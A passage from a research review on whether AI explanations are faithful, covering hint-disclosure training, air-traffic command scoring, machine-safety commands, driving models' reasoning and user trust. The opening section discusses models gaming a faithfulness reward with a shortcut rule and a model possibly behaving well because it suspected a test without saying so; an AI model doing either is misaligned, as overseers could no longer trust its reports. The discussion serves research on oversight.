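A model trained on a faithfulness test may learn to pass it without learning to report its reasons. For example, the teacher's opinions that Cheah and colleagues inserted all recommend wrong answers, so a model could mention the teacher only when its answer matches the teacher's. This rule would usually earn the reward, but anyone could apply it by looking at the question and the answer, without knowing why the model chose that answer.

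The rule should work even better when a question has only two possible answers, because any change must then be towards the recommended one. Both new tasks have two options and the training tasks have three, which may be why Qwen scored higher on the new tasks. No such rule exists for random words, where the training hardly transferred.

Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve results on the other. Qwen showed no clear benefit in either direction. Llama's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 in one direction, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. According to the text, the model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, which would suggest that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. According to the table, it was trained on opinions and tested on random words.

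*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a broader reward that might be harder to satisfy with a narrow rule. The reward scores an explanation by how well it helps an outside observer predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model might explain that it refuses every request that contains the word "bomb" and no others. That would be a bad policy, but an accurate explanation of it would help a developer predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

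In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied a reward of this kind to the reasoning that larger models write before they answer. When the reasoning misled an observer about what the model would do without a hint, they had the model rewrite it to state the hint's influence, and trained the model on the successful rewrites. In one example, the question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning and gave the same answer, but didn't state that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that most people would consider eating the doughnut wrong, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

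On sentence pairs, the share of hint-driven answers that an observer could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two percentage points. The training also worked on new subjects and on new hints that favoured an answer, but it helped much less with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. A combined score for catching influential hints and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

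The same method did far less for questions without hints. Observers became only about 2 points better at predicting the models' answers to related questions, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from the answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning. Hase and Potts trained separately on questions with and without hints and found no transfer between the two.

Karvonen and colleagues report the widest transfer. After training on varied prompt edits, their models were better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although none of the training targeted hints. In the test cases where the hint had no influence, the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, so it couldn't judge the hint's influence just by checking whether its answer matched the hint. The models also improved on conversations from a different source.

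This is good evidence that a model can learn more than one test format. But the trained models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour than Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that had only read the same conversations. They also only had to answer yes or no to a proposed cause, which is easier than finding the cause themselves.

Training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 59% to 68% accuracy at attributing its answers to hints, but Qwen3 8B didn't improve. The trained models' explanations of other behaviour helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

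Li and colleagues advise against relying on trained self-explanations alone when the stakes are high, and recommend checking them by examining the model's internals or by experiment. Examining the internals may not be enough, because when Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, none of them improved the agent's predictions of how prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model shows the effect directly, but this doesn't work for every question. For example, a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test but never mentioned the suspicion, and there may be no prompt edit that isolates that cause.

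## Commands to aircraft, machines and vehicles

A passenger can ask again if a voice assistant mistakes a question about meals for one about airlines, but a pilot who climbs too early or a worker whose hand is inside a machine when it starts may not get another chance. Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Missing the altitude in a command, for example, is more dangerous than missing a radio frequency. The right decision can also depend on facts that the command doesn't contain, such as whether a machine's guard is closed.

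Research on aircraft and industrial machines has mostly tested whether models understand commands, not whether they explain their decisions faithfully, so it provides only indirect evidence about explanations. Driving research tests faithfulness directly by changing the reasoning a model writes and measuring how far the car's planned path moves.

### Weighting an instruction by the danger of losing each part

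*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary scores hide dangerous errors. It uses the example of "climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER", where FL350 is flight level 350, roughly 35,000 feet, and RIVER is a named point on the route. The two instructions share most of their words, but a system that drops "after RIVER" would send the aircraft up too soon, perhaps into the path of another one. For the test set, five air traffic controllers labelled 500 real instructions with their intents, such as altitude control, and their slots, such as the callsign, altitude and any condition.

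The researchers then asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate from 0 to 10 how severe it would be to lose each slot. Altitude and runway averaged 8.82, callsign 8.78, heading 7.15, conditions 5.10 and speed 2.55. The researchers turned these ratings into weights of 1.0 for altitude, runway and callsign, 0.8 for heading, 0.5 for conditions and 0.4 for speed. The controllers disagreed most about conditions, perhaps because a condition's importance depends on the rest of the instruction.

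There are two ways to combine the weights. When every slot is simply right or wrong, the formulas reduce to:

- linear score = recovered weight / total weight
- geometric score = 0.00001^(lost weight / total weight)

Suppose the controller tells a named aircraft to "climb to FL350 after RIVER". The callsign, altitude and condition have a total weight of 2.5. A model that loses only the condition scores 0.80 on the linear scale and 0.10 on the geometric one, while a model that loses only the altitude scores 0.60 and 0.01.

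The linear score adds up the slots, so a correct callsign and condition make up for much of the missing altitude. The geometric score multiplies them. A lost slot multiplies the score by a small number, and correct slots can't raise it again because they only multiply it by 1. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a model reads flight level 240 as 250, which gets a linear score of 0.68 and a geometric score of 0.02. Confusing "Singapore ground" with "Singapore tower" is less serious and scores 0.92 and 0.39.

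GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested without examples in the prompt, with an ordinary F1, which counts all slots equally, of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541. The gap between the two scores means little by itself, because the geometric formula is designed to be harsher, and how much harsher depends partly on its constant, 0.00001. Chang and colleagues report that varying this constant over four orders of magnitude left their scores unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since using 0.001 instead would raise the score for the wrong Singapore controller from 0.39 to about 0.57.

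The danger ratings also made little difference to the totals. With equal weights for all slots, GPT-5.4's geometric score would have been 0.530. Conditions mattered far more, since making them optional raised the score to 0.713. Across all eight models, 50.6% of the cases with a geometric score below 0.10 involved a missed condition.

Some of these losses are less dangerous than they look, because a slot counts as recovered only if the model marks exactly the right words. Models often labelled "turn left heading two eight zero" as a single phrase where the reference had two, but a pilot or a downstream program could still read the heading from that output. GPT-5.4 kept the heading number in 86 of the 93 instructions that contained one.

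The controllers' judgements are better evidence for the geometric score. Five controllers rated how well each of 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated at 0.44 with ordinary F1, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.68 with the geometric score. Controllers also chose the safer output from pairs in which one had a higher F1 and the other kept the critical information. The geometric score agreed with 76% of their choices and F1 with 41%, but the researchers had built these pairs to make F1 misleading.

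### Judging how dangerous an error is

Pilots repeat instructions back so that controllers can catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them with errors, and asked models to rate each one as correct, high risk, critical or extreme. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-plus had scored almost equally at extracting information from instructions, with geometric scores of 0.338 and 0.343. But GPT-4o mini understated the danger in 45.9% of the readbacks, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-plus. Since a model can't understate the danger of a correct readback, the rates among faulty readbacks were about 66% and 7%.

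Qwen-plus was not much more accurate, however, choosing the right risk level 53% of the time, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o mini. Most of Qwen-plus's errors overstated the danger. A model could avoid ever understating danger by calling every readback extreme. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, with 3.1% understated and only 24.4% correct. Adding examples and definitions of the risk levels to the prompt reduced the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini understated the danger to 4.9%.

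Adding step-by-step reasoning to a prompt that already had examples lowered average accuracy on risk levels across four models from 57.3% to 55.9% and raised understatement from 12.5% to 14.3%. The models also had to write a short explanation of each judgement, but the researchers didn't score these explanations. When they trained models on the task, they weighted the words of the explanation a quarter as heavily as the risk level.

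### What danger weighting would mean for explanations

Chang and colleagues applied these weights only to extracted information, so applying them to explanations is an inference. Suppose the gold standard for an explanation of the climb instruction is "climb", "FL350", "after" and "RIVER". An explanation that leaves out "FL350" has a token F1 of 0.86, while one that leaves out "after RIVER" has 0.67. The explanation without the altitude scores higher only because the altitude is one word and the condition is two, and weighting by danger would reverse the order.

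It would also change which words belong in the reference. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's references leave out slots such as city names, but the two versions of the climb instruction have the same intent, and the dangerous difference between them is in the slots. A safety reference would have to include everything the system needs to know to act, including when to act.

Danger weighting would still measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a component could highlight the altitude every time, as the crane's did with the verb. The geometric score also doesn't penalize extra words, so highlighting the whole instruction would get a perfect score unless the scorer limited the highlight's length. A deletion test could also use the weights. If deleting "after RIVER" doesn't change the system's output, the system didn't use the condition, and the weights would indicate how serious that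 is.

### One command with two correct answers

An operator types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" to control a machine with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects when someone reaches in. The system should allow the command if the beams are clear and refuse it if something blocks them. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, point out that no classifier can get both cases right from the text alone, because the text is the same in both.

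A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text is right in one case and wrong in the other. If it instead answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q when the beams are clear and 1 − q when they are blocked. These add up to 1, so it still averages one right answer out of two. More training or a larger model can't change this.

Taukoor and colleagues wrote 209 commands for a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door and a filling station. A separate experiment used 50 combinations of a command and a machine state, 33 of them unsafe. The 50 combinations included 15 pairs in which the same command was safe in one state and unsafe in the other. The researchers gave four models the command alone, then added the machine's rules, and finally added its current state. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both answers right.

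| Model | Accuracy, text only | Pairs, text only | Pairs, with rules | Accuracy, with rules and state | Pairs, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 56% | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 66% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 96% | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 68% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 86% | 11 of 15 |

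Given only the text, Mistral 7B allowed every case and Mistral Small denied every case. Their accuracies differed by 32 percentage points only because most cases were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was 50% for both. The few pairs solved without the state came from random variation between repeated runs. Llama's result with the state shows especially clearly that accuracy can mislead. It was right 68% of the time, but it denied 94% of the cases and solved no pairs.

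The paired design suits its purpose because, in 12 of the 15 pairs, the two states differ in only one value and both obey the rules before the command, so the command creates the danger. When the researchers swapped the states within each pair, the models correctly reversed both answers in about as many pairs as they had solved before. Mistral Small did so in 14. But this doesn't prove that a model applied the rules. Many of the unsafe states contain an alarming value, such as an unlocked door or a pressed emergency stop, and a model could refuse whenever one appears.

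The scores come from a small test that the researchers wrote themselves. The states in it were complete and up to date, and no machine carried out the commands. Stronger models would probably solve more pairs when given the state, but they couldn't reliably solve any without it.

Some decisions need only the text and the rules. Mistral 7B denied 8 of the 35 commands that asked for a value outside the allowed range when it didn't have the rules, and 32 when it did. The prompt also encouraged guessing, because it didn't let the models postpone a decision. Given the rules but not the state, Qwen gave no clear verdict in 37 of 50 cases. Some saved replies mentioned that the state was missing, and some of those then assumed values for it.

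Taukoor and colleagues didn't test explanations, but their proof has implications for them. Suppose a text-only model allows the speed change and explains that 100 RPM is a moderate speed. This explanation may be faithful, since the model had only the wording to go on. But it can't fully explain why the command is safe, because the wording is the same when someone's hand is in the machine. If the model instead explains that the light curtain is clear, it is citing something it never observed. A full explanation has to name the current state and the rule that makes it relevant.

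The 12 pairs of cases that differ in one value could also test explanations, like the crane commands that differ in one word. If a model consistently answers the two cases in a pair differently, its explanation should mention the value that changed.

### Changing what a driving model writes

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a short piece of reasoning, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and then plan a path. They typically take camera images and the car's recent motion as input. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that such a model can describe a scene correctly and still plan a poor path. They think the main risk when the text only describes the scene is rationalisation, where a separate part of the model has chosen the path and the text merely looks like the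 reason.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the reasoning of four models before they planned the path. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision it stated, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since any change of wording can move the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The table shows the average shift of the path in metres:

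| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether real text was present than to what it meant. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the text's meaning. Changing its stated decision moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, and rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about two metres.

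Manalu and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and action weak, but they compare the effect of changing the reasoning with that of blanking every camera, which is an extreme change. It is also unclear whether a car should obey a false sentence when its cameras show something else. A model that resists bad reasoning may be safer, but its reasoning then explains its path less well. Better evidence of a weak connection is that removing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved its path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so on average the model would have driven much the same way without it.

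The researchers also checked whether the cars went in the direction the models stated. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of the 202 scenes where it stated left or right. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. This seems to contradict the editing experiment, in which Alpamayo-1.5 was more responsive to meaning than AutoVLA. AutoVLA's text and path may agree because both depend on the same reading of the scene, even though the text has little effect on the path. Its reasoning would then still be useful for predicting the car's direction.

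Alpamayo-1.5's poor result may be partly an artefact of how the researchers judged direction, which was by the side on which the path ended. The model often writes about small nudges within a lane, and on a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up on the right.

Manalu and colleagues also used image editing to remove the object that a model had cited. The new reasoning never treated the object as still present, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene. The planned path didn't always change to match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning switched from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left away from another vehicle, but its planned path stayed nearly the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

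### Detecting a hazard without braking for it

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They trained a probe on the model's internal representation of the images, and it distinguished scenes with the obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without it almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). Even so, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

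In another simulation, the researchers stopped the car ahead and let the model keep replanning, to test whether it could correct its plan on the way. In the 24 scenes where the model's car had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the stopped car in 13 of them. When the car ahead kept moving, there were no collisions.

The model's written reasoning had little effect on how far it planned to drive. Cercola and colleagues replaced the reasoning with text from other scenes, which changed the planned distance less than any other alteration they tried. Removing the record of the car's recent speed had the largest effect, roughly ten times that of blanking the cameras. In a separate test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead to stand across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned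 distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but it does show that the model's stated intention can change almost completely while its plan stays nearly the same.

The model could brake. When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to steer the path as the model generated it, without retraining, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. The same method reduced the collisions with the stopped car from 13 to none. The model therefore had the information and could produce a safe path, but the information influenced the path too little.

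The probe shows that the hazard could be recovered from the model's representation, but not that the model used this information. All the hazards were simulated. A model can score well on recorded drives and still fail when it approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane at speed, because human drivers rarely do this. On recorded drives, the planned paths ran into a stationary object in only 2.5% of samples. Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the driver didn't need to brake for any of them.

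Across models, understanding a scene and planning a good path also seem to be separate skills. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which parts of a scene affected the car. At one junction, for example, the car moves because of a green light, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. The models' scores on these questions had no statistically detectable correlation with the accuracy of their paths.

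### When the reasoning does steer

Reasoning sometimes has a clear effect on the planned path, and not always a good one. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) describes a simulated scene in which Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning called for an impossible lane change and the planned path followed it. In another scene, the reasoning was correct, but the path went much further than the real driver had gone.

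Seo and Joa found a way to adjust this influence. The model builds its path in several small steps, and at each one they calculate the step with and without the reasoning:

step = step without reasoning + w × (step with reasoning − step without reasoning)

Setting w to 0 removes the reasoning, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and larger values exaggerate the effect. They also trained a controller to choose w at every step. Each setting drove once through the same 300 simulated scenes:

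| Influence of the reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Halved (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
| Unchanged (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning made the car crash more often, which suggests that the text is useful. With only one run per scene, some of these differences may be due to chance. The results are compatible with Cercola and colleagues' finding that the reasoning affects the planned distance less than the car's recent speed does, since a small influence can still change the outcome of a few scenes out of 300.

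The controller improves the driving, but a passenger who reads the reasoning can't tell whether the controller gave it full influence or almost none. The controller learned which settings bring the path closer to the one a human driver took, but it didn't learn to judge whether the reasoning is true.

### Making the path depend on stated facts

Developers can train a model so that its reasoning matches its path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a critic, a second model that checks whether what a driving model observes, writes and does are consistent. Rewarding the driving model for consistency made its reasoning more consistent and its driving more robust in unfamiliar situations.

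Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, instead build the connection into the design, much as select-then-decide models do for text. One model lists facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A separate planner proposes 32 paths, and a program removes any that contradict the facts, so every change of path is due to a stated fact.

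On a difficult driving test, this check raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. Changing the path in the same scenes without consulting the facts also raised the score. The planner scored 2.0 points higher with the check than with those changes, but the 95% interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the gain may not have come from the facts at all. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero. Giving the model's facts to two trained components as ordinary input had no detectable benefit, although one of them changed its choice in more than a third of the scenes when the researchers removed the facts.

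The check guarantees that the stated fact caused the change in path, which none of the models that write free-form reasoning can do, but the fact may still be false. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 scenes in which the check changed the path. An investigator could therefore trust the record of why the car changed its path and still find that the car had acted on a mistake, such as a red light that wasn't there.

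## How accuracy and explanations affect users' trust

An investigator can later compare a car's stated reason with the recorded scene, but a user often has only seconds to decide whether to go along with a system. The explanation may be the only extra information on the screen. The harm a false explanation does depends partly on how the user reacts to it.

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to perform well. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's label. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Users can rely on a system heavily without relying on it appropriately. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

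Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, argue that these overall ratings tend to be detached from evidence of the system's performance. Ratings can also miss changes in behaviour, so some studies measure both. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), for example, counted how often people revised a prediction to match the model's and also asked how much they trusted the model.

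An experiment on hiring shows why both are necessary. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, each with a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, including work experience and final grade, had affected each score. The charts for the wrong scores were also too negative, so comparing them with the CVs should have exposed the mistakes. For example, one chart counted English skills against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English.

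Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who didn't, although the researchers had expected explanations to help people notice errors. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. Reported trust hardly differed between the two groups, so the harm would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone. The researchers found this effect in an exploratory analysis.

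### Three classifiers and three kinds of highlight

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and faithfulness in the same experiment. Their 286 valid participants each labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's labels. Each person worked with one of three classifiers and one of three kinds of highlight, making nine groups of about 32.

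The best classifier, a neural network, had an accuracy of 0.97. The second, a simpler program that the researchers had deliberately made cruder, reached 0.76. The third had an accuracy of 0.03. It had the same design as the best one, but the researchers trained it on inverted labels, so it called offensive tweets harmless and vice versa.

The highlights covered four words of each tweet, out of 14 or 15 on average. They were either the words that most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random, and a third group of participants saw none. To check faithfulness, the researchers gave each classifier only the four words and recorded how often it produced the same label as for the whole tweet. The table shows this label agreement beside the average trust that participants reported on a 19-item questionnaire:

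| Accuracy | Label agreement: faithful / random | Trust: faithful highlights | Trust: random highlights | Trust: no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.72 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier that was almost always wrong had highlights about as faithful as those of the one that was almost always right, with label agreement of 0.97 and 0.98 respectively. Inverting the labels had made it inaccurate without making its decisions harder to explain. Participants also rated it as less predictable than the best classifier, although reversing its labels would have given the correct ones nearly every time.

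In a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, accuracy had the largest effect on users' reported trust. Users reported more trust in every version of a more accurate classifier than in any version of a less accurate one. Adding highlights as explanations never raised trust. At medium accuracy, random highlights lowered it but faithful ones didn't. At high accuracy, both kinds lowered it. The researchers suggest that people expect human-like reasons, so even faithful highlights can disappoint them when those highlights reflect statistical patterns.

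With the best classifier, the participants who reported the most trust followed its mistakes least often. They saw no highlights, and they changed a correct label to match a mistake in 6% of the possible cases, compared with 17% for participants with random highlights and 36% for those with faithful highlights. However, this classifier made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so the gap between 6% and 36% comes from roughly ten people. The researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

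### Highlights that drift off target

Random words are an extreme case, since a real explanation is more likely to be partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) degraded explanations in steps, on a task where people had no prior sense of the right answer. They generated meaningless wavy curves and added either a peak or a valley to each, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B.

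A coloured band showed which part of the curve the AI had used. At 100% correctness, the band was centred on the added peak or valley. At the lower levels, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. Each of the 200 participants saw only one level. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's class for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. This is a test of simulatability with people as the observers.

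| Correctness of the highlights | Average correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were clearly worse at predicting the AI at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and people did not do meaningfully worse at 55% than at 70%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere above 70%. But participants at 70% were only about four points better than guessing, so their performance had very little room to fall.

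Even with fully correct highlights, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the classes, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. A person can evidently learn to predict a system while holding a false belief about how it works.

Participants' ratings did not reliably reflect how well they performed. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although both groups performed barely better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with performance at 100% correctness, and mostly hardly at all at the lower levels. Because every group saw highlights, the experiment can't show whether the poor ones were merely unhelpful or misled people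 who might have done better without them.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

The simulated AI in that experiment was always right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations of answers that were wrong half the time. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics but were unlikely to be able to solve problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25:

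| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation arguing that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Arguments for and against an answer were the most helpful for catching errors, and tied with the full reasoning for the highest share of correct judgements, 60.4%.

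In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with one. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust. Users accepted wrong answers more often only with the one-sided explanation, and the increase was less than four percentage points. The benefit of showing both sides is also uncertain, because it amounts to about seven judgements out of roughly a hundred wrong answers in each group.

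Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI, R1, had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards, so any match with R1's process was accidental. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

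Whether people catch a bad explanation may depend on the kind of error it contains. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning. In some cases they had removed an essential step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants said yes for 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps. They also said yes for 15.5% of the sound reasoning.

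Confident wording, such as "clear" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that users reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but their reported trust stayed the same. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in untampered reasoning from six models. Many of the unfaithful explanations in earlier experiments also left something out, such as those that never mentioned a candidate's gender. These omissions would be even harder to catch than a missing step in an argument, because a reader has no way to see that a cause was left out.

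### A driver who learned what the car was reacting to

Explanations have also corrected people's beliefs about systems, including one on a real vehicle. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) modified a planner that scores possible paths by how closely they resemble human driving. They inserted a layer that rates the scene on named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist", and made the planner score the paths from these ratings alone. A safety driver on a closed site saw the ratings as percentages.

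In one test the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high rating for "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the rating fell and the car set off. In another test the car stopped beside a traffic cone while the rating for "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although there was no such vehicle. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. Although the explanation was wrong about the road, it was faithful to the planner and gave the driver a better idea of what was wrong.

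In the third test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the cyclist rating stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low rating and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate set of built-in safety rules had stopped the car. If the driver had seen only the successful stops, they would have been encouraged to trust the planner more.

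This is unusually good evidence because the team checked two of the explanations by changing the scene, but it comes from one experienced driver and three situations the researchers chose to report. The concept ratings were also often wrong, with an F1 of 0.31 on held-out data. In a follow-up with 120 people online, those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's initial mistaken beliefs (average rating 3.37) than those who saw generic explanations (5.46). This confirms that the explanations change minds, but a convincing false explanation might have changed them just as much.

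### Letting users correct a model's concepts

Concept ratings also let users intervene. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people sliders to correct a concept bottleneck model's ratings and see its decision update. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise diagnosed ten skin images each, and 104 other people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves.

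In blackjack, just seeing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, improved play. With the more accurate of two models, the share of best moves rose from 84.6% without explanations to 91.0% with them. With the less accurate model, it rose from 78.1% to 81.4%.

The sliders had a less certain benefit. On moves where players corrected a concept, they agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% on other moves. Part of this increase comes from the measure, which counted agreement with any suggestion the model made before or after the correction. Players who made corrections didn't play significantly better overall. In the groups that had concepts and sliders but no other explanation, when the model was less accurate, they did better than players who left the sliders alone (84.3% compared with 75.7%), but when it was more accurate they did slightly worse (83.8%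 compared with 86.6%). Furby and colleagues conclude that the ability to make corrections can lead to overtrust.

The skin model diagnosed about 70% of the images correctly. The specialists agreed with its first diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they made no corrections and 65.6% when they did. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections brought trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But specialists who already doubted a diagnosis had more reason to make corrections, and a 70% agreement rate is appropriate only if the diagnoses they agreed with were the correct ones. Diagnostic accuracy was almost the same for specialists who made corrections (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%).

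Corrections generally made the skin model's concept ratings more accurate but its diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suggest that the model weighs the concepts differently from people. Concept leakage would produce the same pattern, and a user who sees a correct change to a rating make the diagnosis worse can't tell which of the two is the cause.

### Changing faithfulness without changing plausibility

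None of these experiments isolates the effect of faithfulness on trust. Papenmeier and colleagues' random highlights were less faithful than the others, but they probably also looked less sensible, since a random word in an offensive tweet will often be one like "the". The researchers left open whether people would accept highlights that look meaningful but don't reflect the classifier.

Baer and colleagues came closest to holding plausibility fixed. Their highlights looked the same at every level, and the curves were meaningless, so people would have no prior opinion about which part should matter. But they measured prediction rather than trust, and their AI made no mistakes. They propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately.

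Such an experiment would need to follow people over many decisions. If two cranes both highlighted "halt" but one actually relied on "now", their screens would look identical until that crane mishandled a command without "now". The experiment should measure whether operators foresee that failure, which a trust rating after a single command can't capture.

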